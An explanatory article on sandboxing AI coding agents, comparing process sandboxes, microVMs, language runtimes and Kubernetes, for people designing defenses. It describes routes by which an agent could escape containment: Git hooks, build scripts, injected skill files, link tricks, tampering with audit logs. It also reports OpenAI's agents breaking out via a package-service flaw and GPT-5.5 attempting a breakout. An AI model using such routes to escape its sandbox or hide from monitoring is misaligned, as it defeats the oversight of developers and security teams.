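Even with the firewall available, no rule could single out the processes OpenAI wanted to block. Windows can't apply a firewall rule to an invented SID on a token's list. A rule for the Codex program would have missed Git, Python and everything else it starts, while a rule for Python would have blocked the developer's own Python programs too. A rule for the developer's account would have blocked the developer's own traffic. Blocking particular ports or addresses wouldn't have worked either, because OpenAI wanted to stop all outside traffic from those processes.

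Firewall rules can apply to specific user accounts, so OpenAI created separate accounts for the sandbox. The setup program, which now requires administrator approval, creates `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. Firewall rules block all outbound traffic from the offline account but don't restrict the online account. Commands run under one of these accounts, still with a write-restricted token. The kernel now enforces the network limit whether or not a program cooperates.

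The new sandbox accounts could not read much of what the developer could, because one Windows user normally can't read another's personal folder. The setup program therefore grants them read access to the developer's folder and to the main system and program folders, working in the background because this can take a while. Codex also could not start a restricted command directly under another account, so it now starts a helper program as the sandbox user, and the helper creates the restricted token and launches the command. The finished design has four layers: Codex itself, the setup program, the helper and the command.

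The result is slower to change than a Seatbelt profile, because a new rule can require updating permissions on many real files. It also depends on administrators, since some company laptops forbid new accounts or firewall changes. Codex can then fall back on the version that doesn't need administrator rights, which has weaker network limits. Zed and Cursor instead run their Linux sandboxes inside Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows, and Claude Code does the same if the user starts it there. In an ordinary Windows session, Claude Code runs commands with no sandbox.

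### Files that other programs act on later

All four products let the agent write to the workspace but make parts of it read-only. They protect files that a program outside the sandbox will later read and act on. If the agent could write a Git hook, for example, Git would run it with all of the developer's permissions the next time the developer committed a change from an ordinary terminal. An editor's settings can also name programs for the editor to start. The agent's own settings are at least as sensitive, since a command that could edit them could grant itself more access.

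| Product | Git data | Editor settings | Agent settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Hooks and configuration | `.vscode`, `.idea` | Settings, hooks, skills, commands, custom agents |
| Codex | All of `.git` | None listed | `.codex`, `.agents` |
| Cursor | Hooks and configuration | `.vscode`, workspace files | `.cursorignore` and `.cursor`, except rules, skills, commands and custom agents |
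| Zed | All of `.git` | None listed | None listed |

Protecting all of `.git` is simpler and safer than protecting parts of it, but Git has to write there to record a commit. Codex therefore requires approval for a commit. Zed does not let the agent request write access to `.git` from inside the sandbox. Claude Code and Cursor protect only the parts that can cause other programs to run.

Cursor and Anthropic also disagree about whether sandboxed commands should be able to write skills and similar files, which hold instructions for future sessions. Cursor allows it, so an agent can improve its own guidance. An injected instruction could be written to these files too and steer a later session, although that session's commands would still run in the sandbox.

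No list of protected paths can be complete, because the purpose of a coding agent is to write code that someone will run. If the agent changes a build script, the script runs unrestricted the next time the developer builds the project from a normal terminal. Some language servers, programs that check code as a developer types, run project code automatically. Zed calls the list of such routes out of the sandbox almost endless and says sandboxing alone can't block them all. It advises developers to review changes before committing them and to turn off language servers that execute project code. OpenAI gives a similar warning about build steps and startup files.

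### Settings that loaded too early

Write protection keeps the agent from planting dangerous settings, but a downloaded project can already contain them. Claude Code therefore asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Anthropic found that Claude Code, at startup, read the project's settings before it showed the question, and those settings could contain commands to run automatically. This exposed even developers who had only downloaded a colleague's proposed change to review it.

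The sandbox could not have helped, because Claude Code runs such hooks outside it. To fix this, Claude Code now waits for the user to accept before using a project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet, even if it feels local.

The user's decision to trust a folder still matters, because the folder's settings can then exempt commands from Claude Code's sandbox unless an administrator has made the sandbox mandatory. The folder's settings can't turn off the file limits altogether. Anthropic allows that change only from the user's own settings, the command line or an administrator.

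### The failing test in a process sandbox

The developer with the failing test now turns on Claude Code's sandbox. Claude Code can still read the project as before. Installing the missing package requires access to a registry, but the list of approved hosts starts empty, so Claude Code pauses the command and asks for approval. Cursor allows the common registries by default. Codex blocks network access by default, and UT Austin's slides warn students that installations fail until they turn it on.

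The package manager may also need to write to its cache, which is usually outside the workspace. Anthropic recommends making that folder writable, since exempting the package manager from the sandbox would give it the user's full access. Any script that comes with a package then runs under the sandbox's limits. It can damage the project and read most of the disk, but it can't change the developer's shell startup files or contact an unapproved host.

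The tests can mostly run without prompts, and their temporary files go to a dedicated folder. Some tools need adjustment. For example, the JavaScript test runner Jest can use a program called Watchman to detect file changes, but Watchman doesn't work in the sandbox, so the developer has to run Jest without it.

Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so the developer has to exempt the command that starts the database. That command then runs with the developer's full access and follows a workspace configuration file that the agent can edit. The developer should at least read the file before approving the command.

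Even when the database is running, the tests can't reach it. On macOS, one setting allows the connection, but it also allows connections to every other service on the machine that listens for local connections. On Linux, a sandboxed command has its own private version of the local network, and the setting has no effect. Anthropic's remedy is to run the tests outside the sandbox, which removes most of the protection while the new package and the agent's own code are running. Where the project permits it, it is better to install the database as an ordinary program and start it in the same command as the tests, because a sandboxed command can connect to servers it started itself.

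The commit succeeds in Claude Code, and any existing project hooks run inside the sandbox. The agent can then push the commit if the user approves the host, but on macOS, SSH connections fail even to approved hosts.

### What stays outside the boundary

By default, commands in all four sandboxes can read files far beyond the project. Tools need system libraries, compilers and settings from all over the disk, and a narrow rule would break many of them. But the default also lets commands read files that contain passwords and keys. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so it hides only those the user names. Once a command has read a secret, only the network rules keep that secret from leaving the machine.

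Narrower options are now available, but the user or an administrator has to choose them. On October 1, 2026, Cursor added a mode in which the agent needs approval to read outside the workspace, while sandboxed commands can still read the system files that common tools require. Claude Code has a setting that blocks the user's home folder and other places that hold personal files. Codex users can write a profile that allows only the project and a minimal set of system paths.

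The boundary also applies to commands, which are only part of what an agent can use. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code's own tools for reading, editing and fetching web pages are outside the sandbox. They follow permission rules instead, so the reading tool may still be able to open a file that the sandbox hides from commands. MCP servers, add-on programs that give an agent extra tools, run with the user's full access when they are on the same machine. OpenAI likewise has separate controls for MCP servers, app connectors and browser use. In Zed, the sandbox covers the agent's terminal and web-fetching tools but not its editing tool or any outside agent that the user connects.

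For these reasons, Anthropic considers the command sandbox not enough on its own for fully unattended work. A user can run all of Claude Code, including add-ons, inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. In a container or virtual machine, Claude Code loses some of the direct access to the developer's tools that made the local design attractive.

All of these sandboxes also depend on the kernel that runs the developer's other programs, and a flaw in that kernel can defeat a process sandbox just as it can defeat a container. Zed reminds its users that operating systems have had bugs in their security features before. Anthropic reports that across its products the standard isolation tools held, and that the flaws were in the code its own engineers had written around them. That evidence comes from a single company, though, and includes only the failures that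 somebody noticed.

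## The case for giving the agent its own virtual machine

A process sandbox runs the agent's commands on the developer's own kernel but restricts what they can do. Docker, Prasakis and the makers of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, prefer to give the agent a virtual machine (VM), let it do almost anything inside, and delete the VM if something goes wrong. The VM acts as a separate computer with its own kernel, which keeps the host's kernel out of the agent's reach.

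Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that a coding agent installs system packages, runs test suites and builds containers, so Docker gives it the same complete environment a human developer would have, including administrator rights. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), an essay by a member of the company's Captains program for outside experts, says that giving untrusted code root access seemed like a mistake at first. The writer came to accept it because the agent needs root access to do its job and the VM keeps the consequences away from the laptop.

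Anthropic gave Cowork a virtual machine for a different reason. Many of Cowork's users can't read shell commands, so the product needed a boundary that never requires them to approve an exception. Felix, who works on Cowork at Anthropic, adds that the team wanted Claude to have a computer separate from the user's that it could reconfigure freely while writing scripts for a task.

Supporters of this claim acknowledge its limits. The Captain's essay describes hardened containers as good enough when a developer reviews every step the agent takes, and reserves microVMs for agents that work unsupervised. Prasakis regards containers as weaker than microVMs but treats the comparison with Seatbelt as an open research question, because Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but enforces a strict policy inside it.

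### How a microVM works

A virtual machine monitor is a program on the host that sets up a VM and runs its devices, with help from the hypervisor in the host's operating system. Starting a sandbox involves five parts:

1. **The monitor.** It asks the hypervisor for virtual processors and sets aside a block of memory, which the guest sees as all the memory there is.
2. **The guest kernel.** The monitor loads a small Linux kernel into that block and starts it. Guest programs run directly on the real processor, which translates every memory address through a table that only the host can change. The table leads to the guest's own block and nowhere else.
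3. **The virtual devices.** The guest has no real disk or network card. To read from its disk, the guest kernel leaves a request in memory and signals the monitor, which does the reading and puts the data back.
4. **The shared folder.** One device handles requests for files instead of disk blocks. The guest names a file in the shared folder, and a program on the host opens it. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes both use a system called VirtioFS for this.
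5. **The channel to the host.** A virtual socket carries keystrokes, output and control messages between guest and host without using a network.

If a command in the guest looks for the developer's SSH keys, the guest kernel searches the guest's disk and finds nothing. A process sandbox can block access to the keys only if someone has marked the file as sensitive. With a VM, nobody has to list the developer's secrets, as long as they are outside the shared folder.

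The devices are also where a VM is most exposed. Each one is host code that handles requests from a possibly hostile guest, and a flaw in that code could let the guest escape. A conventional VM emulates a lot of hardware so that it can run almost any operating system, while a microVM supports only a few devices. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* cites Firecracker, which starts faster because it leaves out much of the usual hardware emulation.

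The host's safety depends mostly on the narrow interface between the guest and the monitor. Prasakis stresses that the agent faces a stripped-down Linux kernel with less code to attack, but this matters less because SideKernel's threat model already assumes an agent with full privileges inside the guest. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's VM, and only two would still hold against an agent that had gained administrator rights in the guest. The guest enforces the other four, which Anthropic deliberately kept minimal.

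### A private Docker engine

The database step in the failing-test example caused the most trouble in a process sandbox, because the agent had to use the developer's own Docker service. The same risk arises if an agent in a container connects to the host's Docker Engine, the service that builds and runs containers. The agent could instead run a second engine inside its own container, known as Docker-in-Docker, but that engine needs elevated privileges, which weaken the container's isolation.

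Docker puts the second engine inside the VM, so its privileges apply only there. When the agent builds an image or starts a database, the command goes to this private engine, which has no connection to the developer's containers. Docker's *Architecture* still recommends sharing the host's engine with tools the user trusts, and using Docker-in-Docker for continuous-integration services.

The drawback is that sandboxes don't share images, so three agents working on the same project would each download and store the same database image. Docker also has a commercial interest in the premise that agents will run many containers. The private engine only adds overhead for a project that doesn't use containers.

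### Why Docker wrote its own monitor

Firecracker was the obvious candidate, but Amazon designed it for Linux servers. It relies on KVM, the Linux kernel's hypervisor, so it doesn't run natively on macOS or Windows, which many developers use. Docker considered adding translation layers for those systems but concluded that they would be fragile. It built its own monitor, which calls the hypervisor that each operating system already provides: Apple's Hypervisor framework, the Windows Hypervisor Platform or KVM. Docker also wanted the sandbox to start quickly and work well on every platform, because developers would otherwise be tempted to run the agent without it.

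This choice gives up some of the benefit of Firecracker's track record. Amazon has run customers' code in Firecracker for years, whereas Docker's monitor is new and closed-source, as Prasakis notes of Docker Sandboxes as a whole. In Anthropic's experience, the custom parts of a sandbox fail before the standard ones, which is a reason for caution. The hypervisors underneath are well established, so the doubt is mainly about Docker's code for devices and shared folders.

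### SideKernel, a small documented example

Prasakis's SideKernel shows how little a person needs to build such a sandbox on a Mac. Its monitor is a Swift program built on Apple's Virtualization framework, which provides ready-made virtual devices and is higher-level than the tool Docker uses. The guest runs a precompiled Linux kernel from the Kata Containers project and a set of Ubuntu system files that SideKernel assembles on first use. SideKernel accepts only the exact versions whose cryptographic fingerprints Prasakis recorded. The first program to start in the guest is a small helper that connects the shared folder, provides a terminal and watches for newly opened network ports.

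When a developer types `sk` in a project folder, SideKernel starts a new microVM and mounts the folder in it with write access. Prasakis reasons that Claude Code would have had access to the same folder if the developer had started it on the Mac, though security designers usually prefer to share nothing until the user asks. If the agent needs a file from elsewhere, it can request it from inside the VM, and the user approves or refuses in a window outside. When a program in the VM opens a port, SideKernel makes it reachable from the Mac. A hostile agent could expose a malicious service this way, a risk Prasakis accepts for convenience.

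The VM disappears when the session ends, along with any software the agent installed. If the user types `save`, SideKernel stores the changes as a layer over the original system files, and later VMs start with that layer. If the user saves after a malicious package has run, the next VM may start with the damage. Docker Sandboxes also keep installed packages and the agent's history until the user deletes them.

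SideKernel has not had a formal security review, and Prasakis tested it only on Macs with M1 and M4 chips. Its Linux guest is unsuitable for testing native Mac applications, which supports one of Cursor's objections to virtual machines.

### Claude Cowork moves its agent out

The first version of Claude Cowork, including the harness it shared with Claude Code, ran entirely inside a VM. The only parts of the user's computer the VM could access were the workspace folder the user had chosen and a folder of Claude's settings. Claude ran as an ordinary Linux user and did not know that it was in a sandbox.

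Anthropic saw a security advantage in running the harness inside the VM. Claude Code's harness can let a command run outside its sandbox, but in Cowork's first design, no program outside the VM was authorized to make such an exception.

The design turned out to be brittle because if the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working and Claude couldn't help find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution in the VM. It also moved local MCP servers to the host because they were hard to audit inside the VM, could break when Anthropic updated the VM, and in some cases had to communicate with databases or other programs on the host.

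Anthropic judged the effect on security minimal because the VM still controls which files and network connections are available to the code that Claude runs. That seems right for the code, but Cowork's own file and web tools now run on the host too. According to Anthropic's description of Cowork's local sessions, a permission system in the application enforces the folder rules for those tools. A flaw in that system could expose files that the first version kept behind the VM's boundary. On the Pro and Max plans, the local design now applies only to tasks that started on the device before October 6, 2026.

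### Inside or outside the sandbox

Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel run the whole agent in the VM. Developers can use an existing agent without modifying it, and the VM isolates the agent's built-in tools as well as its shell commands. Mendral, whose agent serves whole engineering teams, notes that a harness inside the sandbox also stores its memories and skills there, as files next to the code it is working on.

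OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends keeping the harness outside the sandbox, so that logins, audit logs, human review and crash recovery data don't depend on any one sandbox. If the harness ran inside the VM, an agent with full rights there could tamper with the records of its own work.

Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, describes a version of this for a developer's own computer, built with the AI research lab Prime Radiant. The agent runs on the Mac as usual and sends its commands to a small server on the same machine, which runs them in a Linux sandbox. Willison chose this arrangement so that the agent could not modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and because a boundary between separate programs is easier to audit. Willison also had in mind cheaper and locally run models, which make more mistakes and are more vulnerable to prompt injection. An external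 sandbox works with any agent and does not depend on a model's judgment, unlike the classifier models that review actions in Claude Code and Codex, which come with those products.

Willison published three prototypes on November 16, 2026. One uses Apple's container tool, which gives each container a lightweight VM. Another uses Microsoft's Quicksand with QEMU, a long-established program for running virtual machines. The third needs no hypervisor because it emulates an entire PC in software inside an ordinary process. All three accept the same requests, so Claude Code, Codex or a smaller agent called Pi can use any of them.

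Willison's pattern resembles Cowork's second design, except in how it handles file tools. In the Pi demonstration, the developer replaces the agent's built-in tools with versions that read and write files through the sandbox, whereas Cowork's file tools work on the host. A harness outside the sandbox can therefore be about as well contained as one inside it if all its tools go through the sandbox, but any tool left on the host needs its own protection.

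### The failing test in a microVM

The developer now runs Claude Code in Docker Sandboxes. Docker starts a microVM with the agent already installed and mounts the project at the same path it has on the host. The agent reads the project normally, and the file paths in error messages also work on the host.

An agent in its own virtual machine can install missing packages and system libraries without a prompt if the network policy allows access to the package registry. Scripts that come with a package can damage the project and anything else in the virtual machine, but they can't read the developer's home folder. On a Mac, though, the package manager may put compiled Linux programs in the shared project folder, and the developer would have to reinstall those packages before running the tests directly on the Mac.

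Running the tests and the database is much easier in a virtual machine than in a process sandbox. The machine's private Docker engine downloads the database image and starts it, and the tests connect to it inside the guest. The developer doesn't have to exempt Docker from the sandbox or run the tests outside it. To open the application in a browser on the host, the developer forwards a port.

The commit also succeeds, and any hooks run in the guest. But Docker's default protects less at this step than the process sandboxes do, because the agent can write to the whole project folder, including the Git hooks, editor settings and agent settings that Claude Code's sandbox keeps read-only.

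Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a clone mode that closes this gap. Docker mounts the project read-only, and the agent works on a private copy inside the VM. The developer then fetches the agent's commits and decides which to merge. Git clones only committed history, so the developer should first commit any unfinished work the agent needs. Clone mode seems the better choice for unattended work, though the developer must still review the code before running it.

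### What still crosses the boundary

A useful agent needs some connection to the developer's work, and each connection is an exception to the isolation. Docker documents several of them for its local sandboxes:

| Connection | What the agent can do | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Project folder, mounted directly | Read and change the developer's files | Altered scripts or settings may run later on the host |
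| Project folder, clone mode | Read the original, change only a copy | Passwords stored in the project remain readable |
| SSH agent | Ask the host to sign data or log in with the developer's keys | Any process in the guest can ask |
| Shared skills | Use instructions stored on the host | With write access, one sandbox can influence another |
| Local MCP servers | Use tools that run on the host | The tools have the host's permissions |
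| Clipboard | Write text to the host's clipboard | The developer may paste it without checking |

Sharing a folder can give the agent access to more than the user intended. Anthropic warns that software must follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, before it checks whether a path is allowed. Otherwise a link inside an approved folder can lead out of it. Docker doesn't follow such links out of the workspace, but it warns about hard links, which give one file a second name. If a file in the workspace also has a name elsewhere on the disk, the agent's edits can change it there too. Clone mode prevents this.

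Anthropic and Docker concede that a VM can't protect the files it shares with write access. Cowork offers read-only folders and a mode that lets Claude write files but not delete them. That mode limits accidents, but a bad edit can do as much damage as a deletion. The Captain's essay on Docker's site describes how Claude Code migrated 146 blog posts and 6,024 images before the writer used a sandbox. The writer checked the site's appearance and performance scores but did not read every changed file, and had never opened the folder that holds Git hooks. A microVM would not have caught a harmful change there. Docker advises users to review an agent's files as they would a stranger's contribution, and to check the hooks separately because Git's usual diff omits them.

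A VM also does nothing about weaknesses in the services around it. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a package service they were allowed to contact. Cloud Native Now presents the break-in as evidence that containers are not enough for agents, but an agent in a microVM with access to the same service could presumably have taken the same route. The article acknowledges that virtual machines need other defenses around them.

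*Why MicroVMs*, a Docker marketing piece, says that running a VM involves no tradeoff, but the company's architecture page acknowledges that the VM and its private engine use more resources. VMs can also cause compatibility problems. In a test build for the Captain's essay, one program was written for a guest that manages memory in smaller units. The build produced the right files but reported a failure, and finding the cause took half an hour. MicroVMs also cannot run everywhere. Willison (2026) asked a Claude model to test one in Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code, but that environment was itself a microVM and could not start another inside it.

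The drawback that most surprised Anthropic was that the virtual machine hides Claude's activity from companies' security teams. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to monitor running programs for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine appears to that software as a single hypervisor process, and the isolation that protects the host from Claude also prevents the software from inspecting programs inside the guest. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterward, but Anthropic concedes that this doesn't replace live monitoring, and it advises anyone building a similar product to raise the subject with security teams early.

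## The case for a lightweight language runtime

Process sandboxes and microVMs both begin with a complete computer, real or virtual, and limit what the agent can reach from it. Samuel Colvin, founder of the Python software company Pydantic, argued at the World's Fair that many agents need far less. These agents write programs of a few lines that call tools, process the results and return an answer. Pydantic argues that such programs need no shell, compiler or package manager. It also argues that the companies that sell sandboxes benefit from the belief that every agent needs a full Linux machine.

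Colvin's alternative is a language runtime, a program that executes code in one programming language. The runtime starts with no access to files, the network or other programs, and the developer adds each thing the code may use. Pydantic considers it backwards to start with everything and remove the dangerous parts, because each restriction is another chance to make a mistake. It cites the trouble Cursor had with this approach on several operating systems.

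### Why agents write so many short programs

An agent that searches 100 files for to-do notes may need 100 round trips to the model, because every tool result goes back through it. *Project Think*, by Pai and Reznykova of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes an alternative that the company calls Code Mode. The model writes one program that loops through the files, and only the final result returns to the model. Cloudflare reports that this approach also cut the tool descriptions for its own services from about 1.17 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) to about 1,000.

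An application that works this way runs new, unreviewed code for every user, many times a day. Containers would protect the application from that code, but Pai and Reznykova consider one per session unaffordable. They estimate that if 100 million office workers used agents, tens of millions of sessions could be open at once.

### How a runtime withholds access

A WebAssembly program is a list of instructions for a simple, imaginary processor, and a runtime translates them for the real one. The runtime gives the program its own block of memory and keeps every read and write inside it. No WebAssembly instruction makes a system call. The program can call only its own functions and the imported functions that the host supplies when it starts the program. If the host supplies no function for opening files, the program can't open any. To run Python this way, developers compile a Python interpreter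 to WebAssembly and give it the code to run.

JavaScript has a similar property, because the language has no command for opening a file or a network connection. A browser or server supplies those abilities as objects. An isolate is a separate instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, with its own memory and its own set of objects. Many isolates can share one process, which keeps the overhead of each one low, but the engine, not the kernel, has to keep them apart.

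In *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Varda, Pai and Gupta acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. Chrome's developers responded by also putting websites in separate processes. Cloudflare adds a second sandbox around its isolates, installs V8 security fixes within hours and separates customers it considers risky from the rest.

Pydantic took a third approach and wrote Monty, its own interpreter for a subset of Python. Monty contains no code for reading a disk or opening a connection. By default, a program can read the clock and get random numbers, but it needs the host for anything else outside the interpreter.

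### One file, one function and no network

Suppose a user asks an agent for the total value of some orders. The application puts the order file alone in a folder, makes that folder available to Monty as `/data` with read-only access, and supplies one function, `get_price`. The model then writes this program:

```python
import json
orders = json.loads(open('/data/orders.json').read())
total = 0
for order in orders:
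    total += get_price(order['item']) * order['quantity']
total
```

When Monty reaches `open`, it pauses and sends the host a description of the request. The host checks that the path is inside the shared folder, reads the file and returns the text. Monty pauses again at each `get_price`. The host runs the real function, perhaps with a database password that the program never receives, and returns only the price. The last line returns the total to the application.

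As in a VM, a program that looked for SSH keys would find none, because the host has shared no folder that contains them. The program could not send the orders to an outside server either, since Monty has no network functions. But `get_price` runs with all of the application's permissions. Pydantic's *Security Model* warns that supplying a function that fetches any web address would give the program unrestricted network access. The developer therefore has to write each function as carefully as they would write a process sandbox's file rules.

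### Dynamic Workers

Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers, which entered open beta in March 2026, apply the same idea to JavaScript. A running application passes Cloudflare a string of code, the objects the code may use and a setting that blocks the network. Cloudflare runs the code in a new isolate, often on the same machine as the application, and can discard the isolate afterward. The model receives a short description of what its code may call, written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with labels for types of data.

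Zite, a Cloudflare customer, lets users build apps by describing them in a chat. Each automation in an app runs in its own isolate, with access only to the services it needs. Zite told Cloudflare that it handles millions of execution requests a day this way.

Dynamic Workers also tie an application to Cloudflare's platform. Pai and Carey (2026) joked in *Why Eval++ Is the Next Great Compute Primitive*, a talk about the company's agent tools, that some people call such features vendor lock-in and others call them innovation. According to Willison, Cloudflare acquired the JavaScript company Deno in October 2026, partly to make it easier for customers to run Cloudflare's runtime on their own servers.

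### Monty's limits, and a break-in

A program with no access to files or the network can still fill the computer's memory or run forever. Pydantic's *Resource Limits* describes what Monty does about this:

- **Memory.** Monty stops a program that exceeds its allowance, and it refuses some large requests before it allocates anything. The limit is off unless the developer sets it.
- **Time.** The clock runs only while the program is executing, so a program can wait an hour for a person's approval without using up its time. This limit is also off by default.
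- **Recursion.** A program can nest at most 1,000 function calls by default. The developer can change the number but can't remove the limit.
- **Requests to the host.** Each session can make 1,000 by default, and this limit is also permanent.

Monty's time, memory and recursion limits appeared to work as advertised when Willison had Claude Code test a release in May 2026. But they are less strict than a kernel's limits, so Monty still relies on the operating system as a backup. Monty checks the clock only at intervals, so a long built-in operation can run past the time limit. Monty therefore runs programs in separate worker processes, which the host can kill. Pydantic also recommends an operating system limit on each worker's total memory.

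Monty also had a serious flaw. In *Hack Monty*, Hewitt, a Pydantic engineer, reports on a public contest in spring 2026 that offered $5,000 to anyone who could get a secret out of the sandbox. A security researcher succeeded in less than 48 hours. Monty had a memory-management bug, and a small part of its code bypassed the safety checks of Rust, the language Pydantic wrote it in. Pydantic fixed the bug and reviewed all the code that bypasses those checks.

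The contest showed how much security depends on the interpreter. A program that breaks out of Monty gains the worker process's access, and by default the worker runs on the same machine as the application, with the application's privileges. Pydantic's paid version runs the workers in an otherwise empty container, so a program that escapes can reach much less.

### MicroPython and the browser

WebAssembly can supply that second layer without a container. *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM* (Willison, 2026) describes a sandbox built from MicroPython, a small version of Python for microcontrollers. Willison wanted plugins for data software to run without the application's full privileges, and users to be able to install the sandbox like any other Python package. The compiled interpreter is a 362 KB file.

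Coding agents wrote most of the project, including 78 lines of C that connect the interpreter to the host. Willison is not a C programmer but accepted the risk, because a flaw in that code should at worst make the WebAssembly program fail. An attacker who exploited a memory bug like Monty's would probably still be confined to WebAssembly's block of memory. The runtime also caps memory and gives each program a budget of instructions, called fuel, though Willison was unsure how large to make it. GPT-5.5 tried to break out and failed. Willison uses the sandbox but recommends it only to people willing to take a significant risk.

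Paul Kinlan, a web developer, argues that most computers already have a suitable sandbox in the browser, which runs strangers' code on almost every page. As Willison summarizes the argument, a browser can handle all three parts of sandboxing: it can give a page access to one folder that the user picks, restrict the addresses the page may contact, and run WebAssembly in a background worker. Kinlan's demonstration, *Co-do*, lets an AI model work on files in the chosen folder. The page can contact only the selected AI provider, and the WebAssembly tools have no network access.

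When Willison wrote about the demonstration, the folder feature seemed to work only in Chrome. A browser also protects an application only if the surrounding page is secure. In October 2026, security researchers reported that code in one of ChatGPT's restricted preview frames could take over the page around it because the page accepted unsafe messages from the frame. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

### What the speed figures measure

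Pydantic's *Comparison to Alternatives* has the most detailed recent measurements. Pydantic timed how long each system took to provide a new sandbox and calculate 1 + 1, and then to run ten short commands in a sandbox that was already running. It took most of the measurements on an Apple M3 Max laptop in September 2026.

| Sandbox | New sandbox | Ten commands |
|---|---|---|
| Monty, with workers already started | 0.8 ms | 0.4 ms |
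| Standard Python in WebAssembly | 16 ms | 180 ms |
| Docker container on the laptop | 195 ms | 700 ms |
| Daytona, a hosted sandbox service | 1,500 ms | 400 ms |
| Pyodide, another WebAssembly build of Python | 2,700 ms | 35 ms |

The comparison favors Monty in two ways. Monty's workers were already running, whereas the other systems had to start up first, although Monty still takes only 5 ms when it has to start a worker. Monty keeps variables between commands, while the others had to rerun all the earlier commands each time, which inflates their second figure. Daytona advertises sandbox creation in under 90 ms, but Pydantic could not reproduce that. WebAssembly alone doesn't guarantee a fast start, since Pyodide, which runs on it, was the slowest system in the table.

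A Monty worker uses about 2 MB, not counting the memory its program needs. Varda and colleagues say that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes, while a container takes hundreds of each, but they don't explain how they measured these figures.

These savings matter less to one developer than to a company with millions of users. Pai and Reznykova put a single model call at 30 seconds, so a container's 195 ms would add less than 1%. Memory is the stronger argument, especially for agents that spend most of their time waiting. Monty can save a paused program in a few kilobytes and resume it later on another machine. Some hosted services can also pause a microVM, but Pydantic estimates that the saved copy takes up hundreds of megabytes.

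### The failing test in a language runtime

The failing test shows a limit of this design, although the agent can still read and edit the project. Cloudflare's virtual file system can treat several edits as a single change and undo them all if one fails.

Installing a missing package is harder. Monty doesn't support third-party libraries. Standard Python in WebAssembly can use pure-Python packages, but packages with parts in C must be compiled to WebAssembly. Cloudflare has a tool that downloads JavaScript packages and combines them with the agent's program. It should work for packages that need no native code.

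Running a project's tests is the main obstacle, because Monty can't start the other programs that a test runner launches. When Pydantic tried running Python in WebAssembly, attempts to start a program, open a network connection or create a thread all produced errors. Tests run that way therefore couldn't reach a database, and the database itself, like a native compiler, is a program that needs an operating system.

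Missing language features are a smaller problem when the agent writes all the code, because a model that gets an error message can rewrite its program without them. For example, Monty did not support classes, a common way to organize Python programs, when Willison tried it in February 2026, though it has since added them with some restrictions. By contrast, the developers of an existing web application wrote it for the complete language and won't want to rewrite it to suit a sandbox.

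### Choosing an environment for each step

Cloudflare's engineers don't expect isolates to do everything. *Project Think* sets out five levels that an agent can climb as a task requires:

1. A virtual file system for reading, searching and editing.
2. An isolate with no network access.
3. An isolate with JavaScript packages.
4. A browser.
5. A full Linux sandbox for downloading a project's history, running its tests and compiling native programs.

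*Your agent needs a computer, not a container*, by Carey and Carroll, describes a single tool that lets the agent choose an isolate or a container for each command. Both work on the same synchronized files. For the failing test, the agent would read and edit the project in an isolate, then switch to a container to install packages and run the test suite. Carey and Carroll want agents to need a container for less than 10% of their work. They report that the best models choose well, but give no figures. They also say that some agents at Cloudflare already build and test JavaScript applications entirely in isolates.

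Pydantic makes a similar compromise by offering a separate sandbox with standard Python for programs that need arbitrary packages. Its paid server can pass a session to such an environment. AI Engineer likewise suggests isolates or WebAssembly for small generated functions and a container or microVM for native builds.

Choosing between an isolate and a container at each step saves money, but it makes the agent safer only if something other than the agent controls the choice. An agent compromised by prompt injection could ask for the container every time. It could also use an isolate to change a build script in the shared files, and the container would later run that script. The developer therefore has to set the container's limits as if the agent might use it for every command.

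## Sandboxes in large numbers: Kubernetes or a purpose-built service

Cloudflare's engineers end their ladder of environments with a full Linux sandbox. A company whose agents work for thousands of people needs many of these sandboxes, which it can run on its own servers or rent. Kubernetes, the usual choice for a company's own servers, is an open-source system that runs containers on a group of machines called a cluster. An administrator describes what should be running, and programs called controllers start, move and stop containers until the cluster matches the description.

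### A workload that fits none of the usual patterns

Kubernetes runs containers in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a machine and a network address. Administrators usually create pods through a Deployment or a StatefulSet rather than individually. A Deployment keeps a set number of identical pods running, and any of them can handle a request because none keeps important data of its own. A StatefulSet gives each pod a number and its own disk, which suits a database cluster.

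A coding agent's environment fits neither pattern. One particular pod holds the half-finished work, so no other pod can take its place. It may sit idle for hours while the developer is busy, and then the agent needs it immediately. A March 2026 post on the Kubernetes blog describes agents as "isolated, stateful, singleton workloads". An administrator could approximate such a workload with a StatefulSet of size one, a network Service and a separate disk, but the post calls doing this for every agent "an operational nightmare". Kubernetes' *Overview* of Agent Sandbox adds that the workaround has no way to hibernate.

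Google wants to extend Kubernetes to cover this case. In *Introducing Agent Sandbox*, its product manager Royal (2025) called Kubernetes "the most suitable foundation for running AI agents" because of its maturity, security and scale, but admitted that it still had to evolve. SIG Apps, the group of Kubernetes contributors who look after running applications, took on the work and calls Kubernetes the "natural choice". The argument is strongest for companies that already have a cluster and people who understand it, and there seem to be many of them. InfoQ (2026) reports that 66% of organizations use Kubernetes for generative AI, though the figure comes from the foundation that hosts Kubernetes.

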